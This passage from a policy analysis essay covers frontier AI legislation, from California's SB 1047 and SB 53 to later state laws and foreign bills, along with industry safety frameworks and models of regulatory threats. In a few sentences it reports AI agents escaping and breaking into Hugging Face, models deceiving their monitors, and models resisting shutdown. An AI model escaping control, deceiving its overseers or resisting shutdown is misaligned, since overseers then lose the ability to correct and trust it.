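| Safety framework | Written before training, published with redactions | Published, and the developer must follow it | Published | Required |
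| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | None | None | – |
| Liability and fines | Up to 10% of computing cost for harm or imminent risk, 30% for repeats | No new liability for harm; up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation | – |
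| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks | None of its own | – |

SB 1047 would have required outside audits. A version of SB 53 delayed the requirement until 2030, and Wiener later dropped it. Ten months after that, in July 2026, Illinois's governor signed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

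Critics of SB 1047 argued that AI safety had no settled practices for auditors to check companies against, so requiring audits would fix standards too early. Kohler and Klaus replied in October 2024 that audits could help such standards develop, and advised supporters to keep the idea for future bills. Illinois's later start date gives companies and auditors time to work out what an audit should cover. Illinois legislators may not have got the idea from California, though, because audits are a familiar way to check companies' claims. The working group's report, which was available to anyone drafting a bill in 2026, had also stressed independent evaluation.

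The deadline for incident reports also moved back towards SB 1047's, from 15 days in SB 53 to 72 hours in New York. Again, the link is uncertain, because 72 hours is a common deadline in other fields. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, and New York's financial regulator sets the same deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

### Did the failure prepare the later laws?

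Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, writes that SB 53's success "was shaped by an earlier failure", the veto of SB 1047. The people involved mostly agree. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, presents SB 53 in his office's press release *What They Are Saying* as the product of the working group that Governor Newsom convened after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that SB 53 draws on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. Wiener had an obvious reason to stress the governor's own experts while he was waiting for the governor's signature, whereas the committee's staff had less reason to mislead anyone.

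Some of the shared text is weak evidence that the vetoed bill shaped the new law. Both bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Biden had used that figure in an executive order in October 2023, before either bill existed. Safety frameworks were not original to SB 1047 either. Leading developers promised the White House in 2023 to test their models, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they promised to publish frameworks. CalCompute is better evidence because it was an unusual proposal with its own name and no necessary connection to the safety duties, and it moved from the vetoed bill into the new law with little change.

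The working group is the strongest evidence that SB 1047 had an effect despite failing. Newsom created the group in response to the bill, and the main transparency duties entered SB 53 only after it had reported. Its advice also made another veto more awkward, because Newsom would have had to reject recommendations he had asked for. In early September 2025 Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 that month at about 75%. Ball later praised SB 53 as more balanced than the vetoed bill, as did Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher who had also opposed SB 1047. They seem to have changed their view because the bill changed, so their praise is weak evidence that the earlier debate persuaded them.

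The rival view is that laws of this kind were coming anyway. The EU had adopted duties for the most capable models by the summer of 2024, without a failed bill to build on. Wiener's own office describes SB 53 as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law, and a legislator could have done that in 2025 without drawing on SB 1047. AI was also improving quickly. The working group said the evidence of risks from biological and chemical weapons, and of loss of control, had grown in the three months between its draft and final reports.

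This objection is convincing for the general idea of a transparency law but less so for the law California passed. The sponsor, CalCompute and the expert group all trace back to SB 1047, and without them the state would probably have acted later or differently. New York's law draws mainly on SB 53, whose language Hochul asked for, so SB 1047's influence there is mostly indirect. The evidence for Illinois is weak, consisting only of the general resemblance and the return of audits.

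### What the veto cost

Even if SB 1047 helped later laws to pass, its veto may have done harm. The bill was useful if California would otherwise have had no law on advanced models in 2025, but the veto was still harmful if signing the bill would have produced a better result than waiting for SB 53. People who call the bill's failure productive often overlook the second possibility.

If Newsom had signed the bill, its main duties would have taken effect in January 2025, a year before those of SB 53. Audits would have begun in January 2026, two years before those in Illinois. Neither California nor New York has since required developers to be able to shut down their models. The final RAISE law is also weaker than the version New York's legislature first passed, which allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The final law cut the maximum for a first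 violation to $1 million.

Some of SB 1047's coverage was lost because SB 53 uses narrower definitions. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in by escaped AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, would not meet that test if nobody was physically harmed. The developer might still have to report it on another ground, such as the model having deceived its monitors.

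But SB 53 also contains duties that its predecessor lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report a model that deceives them in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, a requirement Wiener's office calls a world first. Losing the earlier bill's liability provisions may also matter less than it seems, because injured people can still sue for negligence. Transformer suggests published frameworks could help them by showing a court what precautions the industry considers normal.

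SB 1047 might not have survived intact either, had it become law. Companies might have challenged it in court, or the legislature might have postponed it. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, and a stricter California law might have won that proposal more votes. The year's delay is fairly certain, but nobody can know how much of SB 1047 would still have been in force in 2026.

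### Bills without a successor

A law followed SB 1047, but other prominent AI bills have had no successor. One of these, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, started with better prospects because it was a government bill. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, publish plain descriptions of the systems and tell the minister about serious harm. Fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

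The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years to write. Critics objected that Parliament would be approving a law without knowing whom it covered, and that officials had drafted it with little public consultation. Champagne proposed long amendments in late 2023, including a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. A House of Commons committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in 2024, but got stuck on the privacy part and never reached the AI part. The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, ended the parliamentary session.

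So combining proposals can also cause them to fail. In the US, proposals benefit from being added to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, but Canada's AI rules were in a bill with no deadline and had to wait for a privacy dispute to be resolved.

The same party won the April 2025 election but did not bring the AI rules back. That June, Evan Solomon, whom the new prime minister, Mark Carney, had appointed as Canada's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic growth. By the end of 2025 the government had introduced no replacement. A voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI survives from the debate. Champagne launched it in September 2023 to cover the period before the Act came into force, so it is clearly a result of the failed bill. Dozens of organisations signed the code, and it became one of the main AI measures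 Canada had, but it was much weaker than the law it was meant to precede.

In November 2023, Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of Britain's House of Lords, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill without the government's help. It would have set up an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in the law. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training a model would have had to give the Authority a record of the data and copyrighted material they used. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but a general election was called that month and the bill died before the Commons could debate it.

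Holmes introduced the bill again in March 2025, under a Labour government that had promised AI legislation of its own. A private member's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it time in the Commons, and neither party's ministers supported this one. By the end of 2025 the Lords had not held the first main debate on the new version. Any such bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session.

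Parts of Holmes's bill resemble later proposals. Beeban Kidron's amendments to the 2025 data bill would also have made developers disclose what they had trained on, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a single AI regulator. But copyright owners had been demanding disclosure for their own reasons, and the committee wanted a regulator that could impose penalties, while the Authority Holmes proposed would mainly have coordinated other bodies. He may have helped to keep both subjects in front of Parliament, but there is little sign that anyone used his text.

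Wiener had advantages that Champagne and Holmes lacked. He kept his seat and sponsored the next bill himself, his party controlled the legislature, and the governor who vetoed his first bill had publicly accepted its aim. In Canada, the responsible minister changed and the government lost interest in regulation. Holmes never had government support, and in November 2026 Andy Burnham still offered no timetable for a British AI bill.

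## Do legislative debates create shared standards for AI developers?

Canada's failed AI bill left behind a voluntary code that dozens of organisations signed. Signing a code doesn't show that a norm exists; it is better evidence if companies follow a standard, use it to justify their decisions and criticise others for breaching it, even though no law penalises breaches. By this test, AI companies had a norm of publishing safety frameworks before any US law required it. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to senators that the government license powerful models, but seeking a licence before release never became a norm.

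### How talk can produce a norm

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes three stages in how governments come to accept norms, such as votes for women and the laws of war. First, a few committed advocates try to persuade others. If enough important actors agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" follows, in which others join largely because they don't want to be the exception. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Many proposed norms never reach the tipping point. Hearings can help at the first stage by giving advocates a platform, and bills by turning a vague demand into precise wording.

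In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams argues that law often works by showing people what to expect of one another. For example, if two drivers meet at a junction where the lights have failed and a bystander waves one of them through, both obey because each expects the other to, even though the bystander has no authority. Law also conveys information. Smokers can learn from a ban on smoking in restaurants that many people object, so some may stop even if nobody enforces it. McAdams was writing mainly about enacted laws, but a well-publicised bill could also shape expectations and convey information to some degree.

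In *Soft Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argue that statements with no legal force, such as congressional resolutions, change behaviour by revealing what legislators believe and intend. Some people comply because they expect a binding law later. Others comply because they think a practice may well be dangerous if most legislators believe it is after hearing the arguments. On this view, the California Senate's 32–1 vote for SB 1047 gave companies more information than a speech by one senator would have, although the governor's later veto sent the opposite signal.

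Shared expectations are not enough to maintain a standard if a company gains by being the only one to break it. The invented scores below show how well a company does with each choice, depending on what its rival chooses.

| The company's choice | Rival follows the standard | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 3 | 1 |
| Publish nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for government approval | 3 | 0 |
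| Release without waiting | 4 | 1 |

With these scores, a company does better to publish a framework if its rival does (3 against 2) and to publish nothing if its rival doesn't (2 against 1). A debate that leads each company to expect the other to publish could therefore change what both do. Releasing without approval scores higher whether the rival waits (4 against 3) or releases (1 against 0), even though both companies would do better if both waited. Debate therefore won't get them to wait unless disapproval is strong enough to change the scores.

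### Companies had safety frameworks before legislators asked for them

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading developers promise the White House that they will test their models |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Several companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
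| February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework |
| 21 May 2024 | In Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks. The California Senate passes SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and xAI publishes a draft |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which makes frameworks compulsory for large developers |

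Anthropic published its framework almost five months before SB 1047 was introduced, so the bill can't have created the standard. Early advocates of such frameworks included ARC Evals (now METR), a small non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. It had advised Anthropic and urged other companies to adopt similar policies.

Part of the idea had already come up in Congress. According to *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the US Senate's official record of the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed "specific tests that a model has to pass" before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, which he said OpenAI had used as an example before. So the industry brought this idea to the senators, who had asked for suggestions.

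Governments did more to spread the standard than to invent it. In the Seoul commitments, made at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK, companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before it opened. SB 1047 had failed four months earlier, so the deadline is a much better explanation than the bill. Upcoming European rules for advanced models may have given these companies another reason to prepare a framework.

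People on both sides of the SB 1047 debate accepted that the practice came before the legislation. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, wrote that the bill "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable" for promises they had already made. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, and had a reason to make it sound modest. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 a year later, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. That claim made Anthropic look good, but the dates of those practices support it.

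The frameworks passed all three parts of the test before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one. Companies also used them to justify decisions, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it released a new model with stricter safeguards than its predecessors. And people criticised breaches of related promises, although these critics could not impose penalties. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. The next month, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing safety information late.

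Legislators then made the norm harder to abandon. Companies that hadn't signed the Seoul commitments could ignore them, and signatories could quietly stop complying. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

The standard has since moved from state law towards federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this route "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The proposal would also stop states from regulating the same risks once a federal law was in place, which would give OpenAI one set of rules instead of several. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican,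 put forward a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), whose title includes the words "National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting".

### Did SB 1047 force companies to "get specific"?

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener says the debate "forced" major AI labs to "get specific" about how policy and oversight could protect the public. He also praises the labs for commitments they had already made, so his claim is best read as being about the rules companies would accept. It could be checked against the companies' letters on the bill.

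In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to sue only after a disaster or when one was imminent, and it opposed the planned state agency. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed it in August to meet several of these requests. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Amodei also wrote that some developers still had no safety framework and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own.

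In a much vaguer letter the same month, OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the risks of advanced AI and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener complained at the time that the letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his claim a month later that the debate had forced labs to be specific. Meta did raise a specific objection, that developers who release models for anyone to download would be held responsible for what other people did with them, but this objection did not offer the public any protection.

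KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a week after Wiener narrowed it. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise testing requirements could quickly become outdated. He preferred a law that made companies disclose their own methods. Anthropic also suggested strengthening SB 53 by requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules.

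OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before the legislature passed it. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. A year later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI's June 2026 proposal called for yearly independent audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and security against model theft, all of which SB 1047 would have required.

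The debate over SB 1047 may have made these measures familiar to OpenAI, but Lehane gave a different reason for the company's recent changes of position. He wrote that the "recent jump in capabilities" was why it now backed some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. According to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026), Altman said on 29 July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, soon after two of OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". Senator Hawley's questions to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the shift, because he sent them six weeks later, on the day Lehane's statement appeared. The break-in itself and the models' growing abilities are better explanations than a bill that had died two years earlier.

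So Wiener was right about Anthropic, which told legislators exactly which rules it would accept. He was mostly wrong about OpenAI in 2024.

### Have the frameworks become stronger or weaker?

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both accept that they should publish a framework, but they differ on what it should cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. At the 2023 hearing, Altman had named the power to "persuade, manipulate, influence" people as a good threshold for deciding which models needed a licence. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, along with the risk that a model might resist being shut down.

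OpenAI's April revision also allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped its original commitment to pause training, whatever competitors did, if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, and added regular risk reports, some with outside review. Anthropic's leaders argued that pausing would achieve little if others carried on. This is the situation in the lower half of the table of scores, where a company that waits loses out to one that doesn't.

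SB 53 was already in force, but it did not prevent Anthropic's change. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks and explain any important revision, but it lets them decide most of what the frameworks contain. A company can therefore legally weaken its framework if it does so publicly.

Some safeguards became stronger after the July 2026 break-in. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. He said it had also added a compulsory alignment test, which checks for unwanted goals or behaviour, before Astra, its newest model at the time, could be used more widely inside the company. OpenAI would slow or stop work, he wrote, if it could not make a system safe enough. Two months later Anthropic delayed training its next model. Promises to stop had thus become somewhat stronger again, but each company still decided when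 its own promises applied.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what he would do if he were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw a licence, and independent experts would check that models met its safety standards. Altman told other senators that the licences were meant for more powerful future models and should not burden small companies or researchers. He suggested that computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that dangerous abilities would be a better measure.

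Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Sam Altman, wanted a safety review like the one the US government requires for new drugs. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing system broad enough for the technology, but agreed with Altman that much more powerful AI would need one. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their September 2023 framework, but Congress did not act on it.

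Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

Cruz phrased his question in a way that invited that answer. He had just compared California's SB 1047 to registering models with the state's motor vehicle department and called the bill "overwhelmingly defeated", although it had passed both chambers before it was vetoed. At the same hearing, Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on how risky a system is. But a licence required before a model's release is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not say he still wanted one for the most powerful models. When asked whether the government's standards body needed to set AI standards, he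 said, "I don't think we need it", while the other three executives on the panel said yes.

| Date | OpenAI's position on tests before release | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Models above a threshold must pass them | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| May 2025 | No specific proposal at the hearing | No, prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| June 2026 | Compulsory federal evaluation | No |
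| September 2026 | Compulsory national rules, based on the June proposal | No such power proposed |

The June 2026 proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to complete evaluations on time. Even an evaluation completed on time would influence the company mainly through publicity, since the company would have to disclose the results and its response.

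Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman took the same message to Washington that week, asking lawmakers to increase funding for government testing but not to require approval of AI models. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, this was consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions, though it matched the company's position in 2025 and not the one it held in 2023.

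One defence of Altman, that the licences he proposed in 2023 were for models that did not yet exist, is weaker now than it was in 2025. He had suggested to senators that a model that could help create new biological agents should need a licence, and since July 2025 OpenAI has released models with extra safeguards because it could not rule out a serious risk of that kind. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" level for hacking ability. By Altman's own thresholds, licences are probably needed now.

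Axios (2025) reported that opinion in Congress had also moved sharply towards little or no regulation in the two years between Altman's appearances. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed at the time that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman offered a partial explanation in September 2026, telling Axios that in 2023 he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework. Even if that is true and explains why no licensing system exists, it doesn't explain why he stopped asking for one.

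The 2023 proposal was also a weak signal. Altman risked little by making it, since Congress was far from passing anything, and it earned him goodwill. A licence requirement would not necessarily have hurt OpenAI either, because the company could afford the paperwork more easily than a small rival.

### Why one standard spread and the other did not

A company can publish a safety framework without anyone's permission and write it to suit itself, but it can't license itself. Discussion could at most have produced agreement that Congress should create a licensing agency, and Congress would still have had to pass a law to do so.

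The two standards also place different burdens on companies. A framework takes some staff time and exposes a company to criticism, but it also reassures customers and employees. A licence could delay a product by months while competitors, including those in China, went ahead. This is why the two standards have different scores in the earlier table. Anthropic's 2026 revision fits the pattern because it kept the duty to publish but dropped the promise that could have made the company fall behind its competitors.

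Frameworks also had more persistent support than licensing. METR explained how to write them, two governments obtained promises in Seoul, and a deadline made it easy to see who was late. Licensing had a few minutes of testimony and a proposal from two senators, but a leading advocate changed sides and the White House later opposed it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the administration told Congress in its early 2026 policy framework not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

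These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to show which mattered most. But the cost to companies probably explains more than the quality of the debate, because licensing received about as much support at the 2023 hearing as a proposal can get from discussion alone. The chief executive of the best-known AI company asked for it under oath, and senators from both parties agreed.

Something close to government approval has since appeared without a statute. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few partners at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". Anthropic has also announced that the government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its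 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By September, officials had reviewed Astra under a voluntary process that can last up to 30 days, and Altman told Axios that OpenAI "of course" took part.

The "of course" suggests that leading developers may be starting to treat government review as normal. But the White House does not plan to publish its review framework, so outsiders can't tell when a company has breached it or criticise the company for doing so. Executive pressure also explains OpenAI's compliance more simply than a norm does, since the government buys AI products and can restrict exports.

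Licensing still has supporters, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes "audits and licensing" as an emerging consensus. That description fits audits, which Illinois now requires and OpenAI wants Congress to adopt, but it is premature for licensing because the largest developers have not accepted that a government should be able to refuse permission. The stalled Senate draft of September 2026 came closer to licensing than any earlier proposal with serious backing, because it would have let the government try to block a release.

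## Why would a company act before a law is passed?

A company can change its conduct because it fears the law that might otherwise follow, even if it accepts no norm requiring the change. In November 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he wanted lower interest rates on credit cards. One business day later the US Senate voted 74–19 to cap the rates at 14%. The largest card companies were then charging 19.8%. The cap never became law, but Stango (2002) found in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* that rates fell over the following year, and that the largest companies, which politicians watched most closely, cut theirs the most.

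### Threats and the promises they contain

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses ten case studies and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, to explain this kind of pressure. A legislative threat also contains a promise to drop the proposed law if the company changes, and the company has to believe both. If it expects the law to pass whatever it does, all it might gain by changing early is time to prepare.

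Halfteck distinguishes explicit, implicit and anticipatory threats. In an explicit threat, an official says what companies must do to avoid regulation. At a 2017 hearing on disinformation, Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet companies that they had to "do something about it, or we will", as Álvarez Ugarte (2026) recounts in *Ruling by bullying*, an article on how officials use threats of regulation. When the threat is implicit, companies infer this from a hearing, a draft bill or a pointed letter. When it is anticipatory, companies act because they expect a demand that no legislator has yet made. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote an official of a US home appliance association who thought the only way for his industry to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Anticipatory threats leave the least evidence, because researchers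 have no hearing or bill whose date they can compare with that of the company's change.

A threat to legislate has to be credible, meaning that the legislator would go ahead if companies refused, and the law has to be likely enough to pass. The threat is more credible if the legislator has made a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, has a reputation for carrying out threats, or is angry enough to act regardless of the consequences. Whether the law is likely to pass depends on the votes, so a backbencher may be sincere and still have no chance of passing a bill. A majority leader could pass one but may not want to.

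Card companies did not give way to every threat. In January 2026 President Trump promised a one-year 10% cap on card rates and threatened "very severe things" for companies that did not comply. They ignored him, and the administration turned to Congress for a law, according to the Bloomberg Law editorial *Capping Credit Card Rates Will Do More Harm Than Good* (2026). In 1991, by contrast, one chamber of Congress had already voted for a cap by a large majority. Complying would probably also have cost the companies more in 2026, because Trump wanted rates of 10%, whereas a moderate cut might have been enough in 1991.

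### What a change of conduct is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A company expects a proposed law to cost it $100 million and puts the chance that it passes at 30%. The company believes that a voluntary change in its conduct would satisfy enough legislators to cut the chance to 10%. Its expected cost, meaning the cost of the law multiplied by the chance of its passing, would fall from $30 million to $10 million. In millions of dollars, the change is therefore worth

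$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 100 = 20$$

so the company should be willing to spend up to $20 million on it. What matters is how far the chance falls. A drop from 90% to 70% is also worth $20 million, but if the chance is 90% and the company can't alter it, the company has no reason to try to prevent the law.

Most laws apply to a whole industry, so suppose there are five such companies. The law would cost each company $100 million, and changing its conduct would cost it $10 million. If all five change, the chance of a law falls from 30% to 10%, with each company lowering it by 4 percentage points. The table shows what one company gains in this case and in three others.

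| What one company does | Chance of the law | Saving in expected cost | Cost of acting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its conduct, with no other companies in the industry | 30% to 10% | $20m | $10m | $10m |
| Changes its conduct, as one of five with equal effects | 30% to 26% | $4m | $10m | –$6m |
| Changes its conduct after four others have, when legislators insist on all five | 30% to 10% | $20m | $10m | $10m |
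| Lobbies, with no other companies in the industry | 30% to 15% | $15m | $2m | $13m |

In the second row, each company does better by leaving the change to the others. Economists call this free-riding, enjoying a benefit that someone else pays for. If all five companies reason this way, none of them changes, although each would have been $10 million better off if all had changed. A trade association can help by getting its members to agree on a common standard.

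Legislators can also reduce free-riding by insisting that every company take part. Once four have agreed, the fifth has a reason to join, because refusing would keep the chance of a law at 30%. But if none of the others has agreed, a company that changes alone doesn't lower that chance, so the companies may never start to change.

In this example, lobbying reduces the law's chance of passing by less than a change of conduct would, but it is so much cheaper that the company prefers it. Having lobbied, the company would not then pay $10 million to cut the chance from 15% to 10%, which would save it only $5 million. So a company that doesn't change its conduct may still have taken the threat seriously and spent its money on lobbyists. In 1991 the card companies both lobbied and changed their conduct. Within about a week the cap looked unlikely to pass, because banks had lobbied the House hard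 and the White House had retreated from Bush's remark.

### When a voluntary change can replace a law

The example assumes that a voluntary change makes a law less likely. Maxwell and colleagues explain why it might, with a three-stage model of pollution. First, companies decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. The public then sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a stricter rule, which the companies would lobby against. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rule results.

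Campaigning takes time and money, so the public may accept a smaller cut if it can get it without campaigning. Companies can therefore prevent a law by doing less than it would have required. If campaigning is very expensive, they need not do anything. If it is very cheap, satisfying the public may cost them more than fighting. Maxwell and colleagues show that companies can prevent a law in more situations when they coordinate, as the five-company example suggests.

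A simpler version in Lyon and Maxwell (2004), *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, leads to a surprising result about likelihood. Let *M* be the cut in pollution that a law would require, *V* the voluntary cut, *p* the chance that a proposed law passes, and *k* the cost of campaigning, measured in the same units as the benefit of cleaner air. If campaigners go ahead, they get *M* with probability *p* and are otherwise left with *V*, and they pay *k* either way. They stay at home if

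$$V \geq pM + (1-p)V - k$$

The smallest voluntary cut that achieves this is

$$V = M - \frac{k}{p}$$

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a law would require a cut of 50 units, that campaigning costs 5, and that the industry's cost is the square of the cut, divided by 100. Each further unit then costs more than the one before.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Voluntary cut needed | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of risking the law | Cheaper choice |
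|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Cut voluntarily |
| 50% | 40.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 | Risk the law |
| 90% | 44.4 | 19.8 | 22.5 | Cut voluntarily |

If a law has a 10% chance or less of passing, campaigners give up and the industry does not have to act. At 15%, campaigners have little hope of a law, so they accept a modest cut. At 50%, they hold out for most of what the law would give them, but the industry has an even chance of escaping the law, so it takes that risk instead of settling. At 90%, the law is almost certain, and the industry saves a little by settling. A more likely law can therefore lead to less voluntary action, which complicates Halfteck's condition that the law must be likely enough.

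Maxwell and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, companies and campaigners both gain when companies head off a law by acting first, because neither side pays for a political fight. One assumption is that companies cannot undo their changes, such as rebuilding a factory to pollute less. A written policy on AI safety is much easier to reverse. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. Campaigners therefore have less reason to accept such a policy in place of a law.

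### Evidence from pollution and credit cards

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on 17 toxic chemicals. US factories' releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not limit them at the time. Releases per dollar of factory output were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of how likely the state was to regulate. Because pollution might itself affect who joins such groups or where they live, the researchers used membership predicted from each state's education, income, voting record and other characteristics.

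States with more graduates and fewer Republican voters may still have had cleaner factories for other reasons. A federal law had required companies to report their releases since 1987. When the government first published the figures in 1989, the companies involved lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value in a day. Some may have cut pollution to reassure investors or avoid embarrassment. The reporting duty was itself a law, so the case does not show what a threat achieves on its own.

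Stango's credit card study has the advantage of examining a threat that arose suddenly and soon faded. In the ten days after Bush's remark, shares in the largest card companies fell more than 10%, while the whole market fell nearly 4%. Investors evidently thought the cap might become law. Companies then began cutting rates. Of the 18 cuts that the largest issuers announced between 1986 and 1996, 11 came within a year of the remark.

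The share prices can also be used to test for free-riding. While the threat lasted, a company that announced a rate cut saw its shares rise by around 10% more than usual, and its rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. At other times, rivals' shares tended to fall slightly after such an announcement. So rivals benefited from cuts they had not made, but the company that made the cut gained more, which may explain why some were willing to go first.

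These results come from only three announcements, however. The gains became smaller and less certain when Stango also counted some cuts announced on 28 April 1992, a day after the date he had chosen for the end of the threat. There were also other reasons for card interest rates to fall. AT&T and other new competitors had entered the market, and better methods of judging borrowers let companies offer different rates to different customers. The case is good evidence that the threat affected companies' decisions in the first few months, but not that it caused the whole fall in rates.

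### Preventing a law or preparing for one

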